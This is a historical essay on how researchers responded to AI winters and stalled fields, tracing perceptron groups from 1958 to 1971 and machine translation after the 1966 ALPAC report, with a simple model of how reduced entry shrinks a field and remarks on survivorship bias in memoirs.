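# How researchers left, renamed their work or persisted in AI winters and other stalled fields, and what this suggests about AI alignment

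## How researchers respond when a field stalls, and how to count it

A research field stalls when it stops producing results, or when its funders stop expecting any. This has happened to artificial intelligence (AI) more than once since the 1950s, and to fields outside computing. Researchers in a stalled field can find other work, apply their skills to a neighbouring problem, rename their research in grant applications, or carry on. The historian of computing Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that insiders' histories of AI mostly focus on government funding. It is harder to find out where the researchers went. The answer may matter to researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, if they come to believe that their own field has stalled.

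### The responses

Four terms describe most of what researchers do when a field loses money or confidence, and a fifth describes people who have not yet entered the field. Haigh's later columns in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* and *Between the Booms*, give an example of each.

- *Leaving* means stopping work on a field's problems and methods altogether. Terry Winograd, whose 1971 program SHRDLU answered typed questions about a table of toy blocks, turned away from AI and became a theorist of software design and human-computer interaction.
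- *Redirecting* means taking a field's methods or skills to a different problem. Peter Hart worked on robots at SRI, a Californian research institute, until the military money dried up. He then made his name with PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists.
- *Renaming* means continuing much the same work under another label. Programs that automated a complicated process by applying rules were "expert systems" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s.
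- *Persisting* means continuing the same work under the same aims after money or confidence has gone. Doug Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in a form a computer could use, in 1983. Its industrial sponsor began to fall apart in 1994, the project moved to a private company, and the company was still developing it thirty years later.
- *Entry* is the flow of new students, postdocs and hires into a field. When AI went out of fashion at the end of the 1980s, grants became harder to win, and openings for graduate students and postdocs suffered.

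These categories are not sharply defined. Hart left robotics but stayed in AI, so whether he counts as a leaver depends on how broadly the field is defined.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew a simpler distinction in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who see a firm or an organisation getting worse can use exit (stop buying or resign) or voice (complain, propose changes and protest from inside). Hirschman at first assumed that exit took almost no sacrifice unless loyalty held a person back, while voice took time, effort and sometimes money. He later wrote that people had underrated voice and that the effort it takes can turn into a benefit. It seems doubtful that scientists can leave so easily, because someone with fifteen years in one technique gives up a great deal by abandoning it and may find it easier to stay and argue.

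Rodney Brooks, a robot builder, stayed in AI and criticized how it was done. In a 1991 paper he complained that AI had retreated into "specialized subproblems", and he championed robots that, like insects, act sensibly without first building a detailed model of their surroundings. In 1997 he became head of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Researchers who persist can therefore speak out or stay quiet, and can keep a field's aim while attacking its methods. Renaming fits badly into Hirschman's pair of exit and voice, because the researcher gives up only the label.

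### Two kinds of AI, and the winters

In symbolic AI, a programmer represents facts as symbols, writes rules for combining them, and has the program search for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. The number of possible sequences grows so fast that a general-purpose system runs out of time and memory long before it finds a sensible action, so researchers of Winograd's generation kept to miniature worlds such as the table of blocks. The founders of the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon favoured this approach, and it dominated the field from the mid-1960s to the 1980s. Expert systems are a type of symbolic AI. Their builders interview human specialists, turn what they learn into rules, and apply the rules to a narrow task such as diagnosing blood infections.

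Connectionism, or neural-network research, builds learning systems from networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons. The builder gives the network examples rather than rules for the task, and a training procedure strengthens or weakens the connections between units until the outputs fit the examples better. The best-known early machine was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. AI textbooks later dropped connectionism almost completely (Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered it in two sentences), and much of the work continued in engineering schools and psychology departments, often as "pattern recognition" or "machine learning". A person could therefore spend a career on learning machines and never appear in a count of AI researchers.

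An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The phrase dates from at least 1984, when a conference panelist used it, by analogy with nuclear winter, to describe a collapse that had not yet happened. Historians agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, but not on whether there was an earlier one in the 1970s.

The main episodes, by date:

- 1958 to 1971: perceptron research rises, then loses most of its support.
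- 1966: ALPAC, a committee that American government agencies had set up, issues a damning report on machine translation, and American funding dries up.
- 1971 to 2012: neural-network researchers work mostly outside mainstream AI, until a network named AlexNet easily wins an image-recognition contest.
- 1973: the mathematician James Lighthill attacks much of AI in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. American military funders are tightening their terms at about the same time.
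- 1984 to 2000: the expert-systems business booms and goes bust.
- 1989 onwards: two chemists announce cold fusion, a nuclear reaction at roughly room temperature. Most physicists soon reject the claim, and a small group keeps working on it.

### How a field shrinks when nobody is likelier to leave

The size of a field depends on how many researchers join and how many leave. A decline doesn't prove that researchers have become more likely to leave, because fewer may be joining.

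Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 300 are permanent staff, a number that never changes, and 700 are juniors, meaning doctoral students, postdocs and others on short contracts. Each year 25% of the juniors (175 people) leave the field, as juniors also do in good times, and 175 newcomers replace them, so the field stays the same size.

Then funders halve the money for new positions, and only 87.5 newcomers arrive each year (an average, since nobody hires half a postdoc). The juniors already in the field are exactly as likely to leave as before. If J(t) is the number of juniors after t years, then

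J(t+1) = 0.75 × J(t) + 87.5

The number settles where departures equal arrivals, that is, where 25% of J is 87.5, so at 350. The field starts with 350 more juniors than that, and the surplus shrinks by a quarter every year:

J(t) = 350 + 350 × 0.75^t

| Years since the cut | Juniors | Whole field | Juniors who left that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 1,000 | 175 |
| 1 | 613 | 913 | 175 |
| 2 | 547 | 847 | 153 |
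| 3 | 498 | 798 | 137 |
| 4 | 461 | 761 | 124 |
| 5 | 433 | 733 | 115 |

After five years the field has lost more than a quarter of its people, although fewer leave each year than before the cut. An observer would probably mistake the decline for an exodus. The field is also older, because permanent staff now make up 41% of it, up from 30%.

A rise in departures could produce the same shrinkage. If entry had stayed at 175 and the juniors' annual chance of leaving had jumped from 25% to about 42%, there would again be about 433 juniors after five years. Someone who knew only the first and last totals could not tell the two histories apart. Yearly totals would give a hint, because the second field shrinks faster at first (to about 880 people after one year, against 913), but a rough headcount could easily miss that difference. The remedies differ, because new fellowships would help if fewer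 people are entering, but if more are leaving, somebody needs to find out why.

Funding cuts can both reduce entry and force people out, since a lost grant may have been supporting a postdoc as well as a place for a new student. Still, Haigh's account of American and British universities after the 1980s boom seems to describe mainly a drop in entry. He writes in Communications of the ACM that he has seen no evidence of established AI faculty moving in large numbers to other parts of computer science, or of AI courses disappearing. He describes damage to grants and, through them, to graduate students and postdocs. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

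This evidence is only suggestive. Haigh did not count departures, and tenured professors are the people we would least expect to leave, so we can't infer much about postdocs from the fact that professors stayed. The conference figures are also an imperfect measure of how many researchers left. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 the main American AI conference was starting to feel like a trade show, and some of the people who later stopped coming were presumably company staff who no longer had anything to sell.

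### What the records count

Membership rolls of professional societies are among the easier records to find. Haigh used those of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, which had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association itself grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, so the growth of computing doesn't fully explain the rise. But joining an interest group takes little commitment. SIGART's bulletin described part of the AI world as a diffuse set of people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. A membership roll can therefore show how widely interest had spread, but not how many members were paid to do AI, and the total could climb even while a few big laboratories lost staff. AI researchers also founded a separate association in 1979, which eventually displaced SIGART as the hub of the community, so a later fall in SIGART's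 membership need not mean that anybody stopped working on AI.

Conference attendance is a closer measure of active research, because people have to find the time and usually pay to travel. But it is hard to decide which conferences to count. Two general meetings dominated AI in the 1980s. By the early 2010s, when attendance had fully recovered, the community had spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Counting only the two older meetings would suggest a collapse, when part of the fall came from researchers moving to other conferences. Adding up all dozen counts some people several times. Recent figures are even harder to compare with old ones. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) uses numbers that organisers report or publish, and combines in-person and online attendance.

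Publication records include authors' names, so if the same person writes on expert systems in 1988 and on databases in 1994, a historian can see the move and date it roughly, allowing for publication delays. But someone has to decide which papers belong to the field, and a keyword search will miss work that has been renamed. Counts of words in books are the extreme case. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in Google's collection of English texts as at its peak, and its use was still falling even though the number of researchers was growing. Conference attendance recovered fully within a few years of that date. Institutions can also disagree about labels at the same time. In the 1970s the Pentagon's research agency classed its speech-recognition programme as AI, but IBM did not think of its own speech group that way.

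All counts also leave out motive. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of more than 40 works on the history of machine learning, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog acknowledge that numerical histories can identify trends but find that they usually offer no way to explain them. To learn researchers' reasons, one has to ask them. An interviewer can find out what other jobs a researcher could have taken, who advised them to quit, and whether they changed a project's title to please a funder. The answers depend on what people remember and on who is still available to interview.

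Grant and payroll records are the best evidence of who left. Investigators can match each person to a funding decision and then to an employer, year by year, and compare people who lost funding with similar people who kept it. This lets them distinguish people leaving a field from people entering it, which is hard to do from totals alone. However, a scientist who disappears from one country's payroll may be doing the same research abroad.

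### Why winners' memoirs are weak evidence

Survivorship bias here means learning only from the persisters who were later proved right, because everyone has forgotten the others. Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten approaches stall, ten people persist in each, and one approach revives. Ten of the hundred persisters were right, and those ten get the prizes and the invitations to write books. A reader who learns about persistence only from their books sees a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 10%.

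Neural networks are the obvious case where looking only at successes could mislead. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio worked on them while they were marginal and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their careers show that persistence could lead to success, but not how often it did, or what happened to people who persisted with methods that never came back into favour.

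Who tells a field's history depends on where people worked as well as on whether they succeeded. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that people from elite laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, and that any cut in American military funding hit those laboratories hardest. If he is right, the field's collective memory overstates how bad things were for AI researchers at ordinary universities, who never had large military contracts to lose. So memoirs can make persistence look both wiser and more heroic than it was.

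Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog class memoirs and interviews as "popular histories", along with the two big insider histories of AI, by Daniel Crevier and Nils Nilsson. They find such works focus on what affected the author, rely on anecdote and promote a particular view of the field. They attribute much of this bias to practitioners' lack of training in historical method. Both are machine-learning practitioners themselves and admit that their classification is rough, but their criticism seems fair.

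An autobiography is still decent evidence that a choice was open to somebody and of what they thought they were giving up, but it is poor evidence of how many others chose the same. To estimate that, one would want to take a list of names compiled before the outcome was known, such as a conference programme from 1986, and trace everyone on it, including those who left the field. Where no such list exists, the next best option is to look at a field whose persisters are still waiting to be proved right, such as cold fusion.

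## Perceptron researchers, 1958 to 1971

Three American groups built the main neural-network machines of the 1960s, and they responded differently when progress slowed. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University redirected its methods to antennas and telephone lines. A group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up neural networks for symbolic AI. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, continued his work at Cornell University until he died in 1971. Widrow's group and the SRI group had both stopped working on neural networks before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969, the book usually blamed in short histories for ending the field.

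The sociologist Olazaran (1993) dates the near-abandonment of neural networks to the second half of the 1960s. Most of what we know about the researchers' motives comes from interviews they gave long afterwards. Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, but neural networks were back in fashion by then, so nobody was a disinterested witness. The three groups were also the prominent ones. Minsky and Papert wrote of perhaps a hundred groups experimenting with perceptrons, and we know much less about what became of the rest.

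### How the groups began

Rosenblatt was a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded his work, presented the perceptron to the press. The machine did not exist yet, so he simulated it on an IBM computer. The program received 100 squares, each on the left or right of a field, and correctly identified the side for 97. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later compared the newspapers to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

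The real machine, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors randomly wired to 512 "association units". These fed eight response units through connections with adjustable strengths, or *weights*. A response unit added up its weighted inputs and fired if the sum reached a threshold. In 1960 Rosenblatt published a training rule that raised or lowered the weights on the active inputs by a fixed amount after each wrong answer. He showed that if any setting of the weights would sort the examples correctly, the rule would find one after a finite number of corrections. Minsky, a schoolmate of Rosenblatt's, said that he had not believed this at first and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

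Each weight in the Mark 1 was a small motor turning an electrical control, and the machine filled a room. Rosenblatt wanted bigger machines, so he toured laboratories looking for engineers who could make smaller weights. Around 1959 he turned up uninvited at SRI, where he persuaded Charles Rosen and Ted Brain to take up the work. The two started informally, got a little ONR money, and won an Army contract in 1960. Their machine, Minos, had 6,600 weights made from magnetic cores, more than any other neural-network machine of the period.

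Widrow was an electrical engineer and cared less than Rosenblatt about imitating the brain. He and his doctoral student Marcian "Ted" Hoff built the adaline, a single trainable unit that fitted into a case about the size of a small suitcase. Widrow once took one to Cornell and used it on a small problem that Rosenblatt's students then struggled to solve with the Mark 1. Widrow blamed the Mark 1's random wiring. Rosenblatt believed that the eye was wired randomly too, and Widrow never changed his mind about it.

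### What a single layer cannot compute

All these machines had one layer of adjustable weights, and this limited what they could learn. The standard example is exclusive-or, a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Suppose a unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ. Each of the four input pairs then sets a condition:

| x₁ | x₂ | Required output | Condition |
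|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, and the last condition fails. No weights satisfy all four rows, so training can't find any. Rosenblatt's theorem doesn't help, because it applies only when a solution exists.

Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, point out that a single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs. With many inputs, it can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible functions.

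An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are 1. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the middle unit, and a threshold of 0.5. When only one input is 1, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are 1, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and does not fire.

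Researchers knew about these limits early on. J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review, and Minsky published his own criticisms of perceptrons in the same journal volume. Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems in his 1962 book, including how to train the earlier connections in a network with several layers and how to separate a figure from its background. He counted the second among the most baffling.

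Somebody had chosen the weights in the exclusive-or network above by hand, and training a network to find such weights was difficult. To train a single layer, the trainer compares each unit's output with the right answer and corrects its weights. With two trainable layers, the trainer knows the right answers for the output units but not for the middle units, and so cannot tell which of the earlier weights caused an error. The units also fired all or nothing, so a small change to a weight usually left the final output the same, and the trainer could not tell whether the change had helped.

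Widrow's students partly worked around this problem with the madaline, a set of adalines that voted. Suppose the right answer is +1 and three out of five adalines vote −1. The machine adjusts whichever of those three is closest to changing its vote. This method usually found a solution if one existed, but it required the second layer to be a fixed majority vote. The group also tried to train the second layer and reported success with a very small network, but never found a general rule. The SRI group didn't find one either. Rosen called the lack of a rule their most critical problem and said everybody was aware of it. Backpropagation, the rule that eventually solved the problem, became widely known only in the 1980s.

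### Widrow's group redirects

Widrow and Hoff had their own training rule, LMS (least mean squares), which they also published in 1960. The unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If d is the desired output, the error is e = d − s. Each weight then changes according to

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η × e × xᵢ

where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. The squared error e² changes with wᵢ at a rate of −2exᵢ, so this moves every weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. For example, take weights of 0.2 and 0.5, two inputs of 1, a desired output of 1 and η = 0.1. The sum is 0.7 and the error 0.3, so both weights rise by 0.03 and the next sum is 0.76. Over many examples, with small enough steps, the weights settle close to the values that give the smallest average squared error.

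LMS measures the error before the threshold turns the weighted sum into a yes or a no, so the rule still works without the threshold. The device then simply outputs the weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are the last few samples of a signal, engineers call it a linear filter. The designer of an ordinary filter fixes the weights in advance, but LMS keeps adjusting them as the signal changes, which makes the device an adaptive filter. The problem of training several layers doesn't arise, because the device has only one unit and its error is directly available.

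Adaptive filters turned out to be useful in several places:

- *Antennas.* The filter combines the signals from several antenna elements. If somebody tries to jam the antenna, LMS reduces its sensitivity in the direction of the interference.
- *Modems.* Every telephone line distorts data in its own way. A filter in the receiving modem learns to undo the distortion of that particular line, which engineers call equalisation. Widrow said that this let a line carry four times as much data.
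- *Echo cancelling.* On long-distance and satellite calls, a filter learns what the echo of the outgoing signal looks like and subtracts it.

Widrow's group worked on the antennas. Widrow and Lehr credit Robert Lucky and others at Bell Laboratories with the work that led to commercial modems and echo cancellers. Widrow said that he and Hoff had invented the rule, but that he had invented neither device. A method from neural networks therefore spread to engineers who had never worked in the field.

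Widrow had repeatedly tried to train networks with several layers, had never succeeded, and thought this was probably why he stopped. Meanwhile the antennas worked, and he could prove mathematically that they would. Widrow and Lehr also place adaptive filtering after the failed attempts at multilayer learning. By 1990 Widrow was a leading figure in the revived field and could easily have blamed Minsky for the interruption, so I see little reason to doubt him when he blames his own lack of success.

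Widrow's dates are less reliable. He connected the loss of enthusiasm with Hoff's departure for Intel, which he put in 1965 or 1966, but Intel was not founded until 1968. Stanford Engineering's obituary of Widrow describes Hoff as an early Intel employee but does not date the move. Widrow may have misremembered the year or conflated two events. The mistake does not change the order of events, because his group published its work on adaptive antennas in 1967 and must have started it earlier.

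When neural networks became unpopular, Widrow's group also changed what "Adaline" stood for, from "adaptive linear neuron" to "adaptive linear element". Unpopularity may not have been the only reason. Widrow and Lehr mention that the neurobiologist David Hubel had told Widrow that an adaline was not really equivalent to a neuron, since it also contained the input synapses and a mechanism for training them.

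### The SRI group changes sides

The SRI group built its machine by hand partly because it had no computer to simulate one on until June 1964. The machine's results were modest. In one test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes it was still making about five errors per pass, and training ended because the projector broke. The researchers tested it only on slides it had already trained on, which is easier than sorting new ones.

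The second Army contract ran out in January 1966. Rosen remembered that each small advance was getting harder and no longer seemed worth the effort. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, had worked on training networks with more than one layer and made little progress. He still thought neural networks would have some use one day, but by 1965 or 1966 he was more interested in other kinds of AI.

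Symbolic AI was also attractive in its own right. Larry Roberts of MIT had written a program that turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored facts about geometry. The program impressed Richard Duda and Peter Hart, the SRI researchers most interested in pattern recognition. It dealt with vision, which they already cared about, so they could change methods without changing subjects.

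Rosen gathered between 15 and 25 people, who met once or twice a week for three or four months to choose a new project. They settled on a mobile robot, later called Shakey. The group did not know LISP, the programming language symbolic AI researchers used, so SRI hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it. Rosen and his colleagues then spent one and a half to two years persuading ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund the robot. Some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew what the group had been working on. ARPA funded the project for six or seven years before it cut the money.

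The group left neural networks but kept its interest in perception. Its members had to learn a new language and win over a new funder, but they stayed together and kept their jobs. Some benefited greatly from the move, including Nilsson, who became a leading researcher in symbolic AI.

### Rosenblatt persists

Rosenblatt had moved to Cornell's main campus in 1959 and eventually became an associate professor of biology. There he worked on a perceptron called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by Saki. Its hardware filled a large room. He wanted it to see a mouse, hear it squeak, and say aloud that it must be a mouse. Even Rosenblatt, the best-known researcher to persist with perceptrons, also worked on other things. He injected rats with brain extracts from trained rats to see whether learned behaviour would transfer, and he looked for a way to detect planets around other stars.

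Rosenblatt could not get the money for the machines he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, said that it could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, and that Rosenblatt never got money on that scale from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. His politics probably made funding harder to get. Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for his funding at ONR, said that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement, although ONR found ways to work with him.

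Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a few years earlier, when the money "melted like summer snow". This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, unless O'Brien was adding up several grants. Both men agreed that by the end Rosenblatt had much less than he needed.

We can only guess at Rosenblatt's reasons for carrying on, because he "left little of his voice to archival record", as Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) remark in *perceptron*, a book of poems and photographs about him and his machine. O'Brien said that Rosenblatt went for the biggest problems he could see, even those unlikely to yield for ten or twenty years, and did not seem to notice that this might harm him. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident on 11 July 1971, his 43rd birthday, so nobody knows whether he would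 have kept going through the 1970s.

### What *Perceptrons* proved and what people took from it

Minsky and Papert started their study around 1963. Papert admitted in his essay *One AI or Many?* that their motives included some hostility and a belief that connectionism was wasting funds and research effort. He also wrote that he was not a neutral observer of the subject.

Minsky and Papert analysed perceptrons with one trainable layer in which each association unit receives input from only part of the image. They needed some such restriction, because a unit connected to the whole image could compute the answer by itself. They proved that telling whether the number of dark points is odd or even (parity) requires at least one unit connected to every point in the image. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. They also proved that telling whether a figure is all in one piece (connectedness)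 requires some unit to be connected to more and more points as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people also cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so the failure hardly counts against a model of human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated a first step as the finished work. Widrow thought the mathematics was good but irrelevant, because his group had been working with more sophisticated networks. This slightly overstates what he had achieved, since he had never found a general way to train them.

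Minsky and Papert proved almost nothing about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to such networks would be sterile, and described confirming or rejecting that judgement as an important research problem. Many people still took their book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. Papert later complained that AI researchers had appropriated the work in this way.

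Olazaran argues that multilayer networks were rejected because symbolic AI researchers had more allies, and that the rejection did not follow from the proofs. Symbolic AI researchers had ARPA's money, the best access to computers, and programs that seemed to be making progress. Rosenblatt had few collaborators left, and Block could only answer that results would come with time.

He is surely right about the logic. He also claims that a problem counts as a serious flaw because of how the dispute ended, not because of anything in the problem itself. I find this persuasive for parity, which matters only to someone who wants a perceptron to compute it. It is less convincing for multilayer training, a problem that Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen had all tried and failed to solve. They would have been stuck whoever had won the argument. A researcher who understood the theorems correctly could still have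 reasonably given up on neural networks in 1966 because of the training problem.

### Why they stopped

For the two groups that stopped, technical failure is the best-supported explanation. People in both groups named the same obstacle, and both groups had moved on before *Perceptrons* was published.

Minsky may still have influenced them years before the book appeared. He had been attacking perceptrons in print since 1961, and his quarrels with Rosenblatt at conferences were well known. Rosen said that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Duda recalled that Minsky had consulted for SRI a couple of times and knew Minos well.

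In an interview published in 1981, Minsky himself said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, that the book had put a stop to them, and that ten years then passed without another significant one. Later he spoke of "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s. Minsky was a party to the dispute, and as far as I know nobody has counted the papers or projects. His claims are also hard to reconcile with the book's own figure of perhaps a hundred groups, and with his remark elsewhere that SRI had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s. The claim about ten years without significant work is too strong, because Stephen Grossberg and others published important work on neural networks in the 1970s.

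*Perceptrons* could have discouraged people from entering the field without driving anyone out. Minsky said that he and Papert had proved all the easy results and left nothing for students to do. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 1970 would also have heard that the approach was finished. This effect seems plausible to me, but the evidence comes from people already in the field, and those who decided against entering it left no testimony.

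ARPA's preference for symbolic AI probably influenced where researchers went more than why they stopped. The agency supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it in a few centres. When the SRI group's Army money ran out, ARPA was the obvious source of a large grant, but it was not interested in neural networks.

Funders were also reacting to the lack of progress. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. Denicoff had a theory that any funding programme makes 80% or 90% of its progress in the first few years, after which progress is slow and difficult. Many researchers had told him that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough. His theory would have been wrong about neural networks in the long run, though he couldn't have known that, and it was presumably right about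 many other programmes.

O'Brien called Rosenblatt a victim of the Mansfield amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's budget for 1970 that limited support to research directly relevant to a military need. The amendment came too late to explain what happened at Stanford or SRI. It may have ended Rosenblatt's last grants, but Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* was published.

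None of this explains why Widrow and Rosenblatt, who both held university posts and were stuck on the same problem, made opposite choices. I suspect it depended on what each wanted. Widrow wanted machines that worked, so a single unit in an antenna was a success. Rosenblatt wanted to understand the brain, which an antenna would not have helped him do.

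## Machine translation after the ALPAC report of 1966

Machine translation lost most of its American funding in the same decade as the perceptron. Several groups had already stopped work when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in November 1966 that useful machine translation did not exist and was not in prospect. Within a year only a few American projects remained, and short histories blame the report, just as they blame one publication for the perceptron's loss of funding. An Air Force laboratory kept paying for translation systems, however, and researchers in Canada and Europe carried on. Many of the Americans kept working on language with computers and gave up only the goal of translating.

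### What the committee was asked

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA had paid for machine translation for about a decade, mainly to read Russian. In October 1963 they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on what to fund next. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired the committee. Two members, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation. The historian John Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that both had lost faith in the field's progress and stopped this work before the committee met.

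In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding machine translation research. The research could be good science relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise to save money or meet a practical need. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly funded it for the second reason, and judged the work on that basis.

The demand for translation therefore mattered as much as the state of the research, and the committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise an industry with fewer than 5,000 workers.

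### How it compared machines with translators

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) in Ohio was translating about 100,000 Russian words a day by machine. Human posteditors then corrected the output. The committee compared the cost with that of ordinary translation:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| FTD staff translators | $40 |
| FTD machine with postediting | $36 |
| FTD outside contractors | $33 |
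| JPRS | $16 |

In Hutchins's (2014) summary of the verdict, machine translation was twice as expensive as human translation. That is true only of the comparison with JPRS, since the Air Force's own translators cost more than its machine. The figures are also not quite comparable, because JPRS counted English words and the others counted Russian ones. A translation from Russian usually has more words than the original, so adjusting for this would narrow the gap. However, the machine's $36 left out overhead and equipment costs, and including them would widen it again.

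The committee judged translation quality partly from a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research. Readers answered questions on Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, the raw machine output and the postedited machine output. The table shows how much worse they did with the machine versions than with the human one.

| Subject and version | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
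|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, postedited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, postedited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Raw machine output was bad but readable. Postediting recovered most of the lost accuracy but took time. The average document spent 109 days at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

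A second test was less convincing. Seven editors ranked ten translations, five from each agency, and generally preferred those from JPRS, but the committee's own statistics showed that the difference could have been due to chance. Six of the seven editors ranked the same unedited human draft last.

The committee also printed output from four systems and remarked that it read worse than the sentences from a public demonstration in 1954. Hutchins objects that the 1954 program could handle only a restricted set of sentences, while the newer systems translated unprepared scientific text. Two of them were also still prototypes. But he agrees that the quality was poor and that the committee was right to be sceptical.

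One of the samples shows why progress was hard. In a list of plants used in space experiments, the FTD machine printed "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both and the program could not tell which meaning fit alongside wheat and peas. Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, called this kind of problem a "semantic barrier". He had concluded that a machine would have to understand a text before it could translate it adequately.

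### What it recommended

The committee recommended that funders support computational linguistics, the study of language with the help of computers, as a science, without expecting better translations from it. It also recommended spending on practical help for human translators, such as computer-made glossaries. In a German military trial, translators without these glossaries took 66% longer on average than those with them.

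Reviewers at the Academy feared that funders would take the report as a reason to stop paying for computational linguistics too, so they asked Pierce how much the field needed. He suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. The agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years, or $2 million a year. If the agencies had followed his advice, people working on language and computers would have had more money than before.

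The funding agencies did not follow the ALPAC committee's recommendation to support computational linguistics as a science. Donald Walker recalled in *A Society in Transition* (1982) that the case for doing so "seemed to frighten rather than challenge the funding agencies". Researchers who took the committee's advice and moved to basic questions could not count on these agencies for money.

### Was funding already falling?

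ALPAC listed each agency's spending. The table shows the Defense Department's figures and the total of NSF's grants to research groups, in millions of dollars, for fiscal years ending in June.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1962 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1963 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1964 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1965 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Some funders had cut their support well before the report. The Air Force reduced its spending on machine translation from $1.5 million in 1959 to under $0.6 million in 1962, and in 1963 the CIA stopped funding Georgetown University, which had run one of the largest projects. But NSF more than doubled its grants between 1961 and 1964, so total funding did not fall steadily. The jump in defence spending in 1964 may have been mostly for equipment, since FTD's system became fully operational that year. Hutchins thinks the Air Force may have spent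 up to two thirds of its machine translation money on computers over the whole period.

The drop in funding in 1965 came before the committee delivered its findings that August. One low year is weak evidence that support was already declining, because NSF had made several large grants in June 1964 that probably paid for work in the following year. The agencies may also have been waiting for their committee's findings.

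The number of articles in the field's main journal is a rough measure of activity. The figures in *Final Report on the Journal MT* (Yngve, 1970) imply that it published nearly ten articles a year in the late 1950s and fewer than five in the early 1960s. The rate rose to about seven after the journal widened its scope to computational linguistics, then fell to about four after ALPAC. Yngve, the journal's editor, attributed the first decline partly to researchers discovering how hard translation was. He also blamed rival publications, stricter selection of articles, and a few groups that kept their work half secret because they thought they had nearly solved the problem. He blamed ALPAC for part of the second decline.

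Support for machine translation was already declining in places before the report, which probably made the loss nearly complete. The report also damaged the field's reputation. Hutchins writes that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about".

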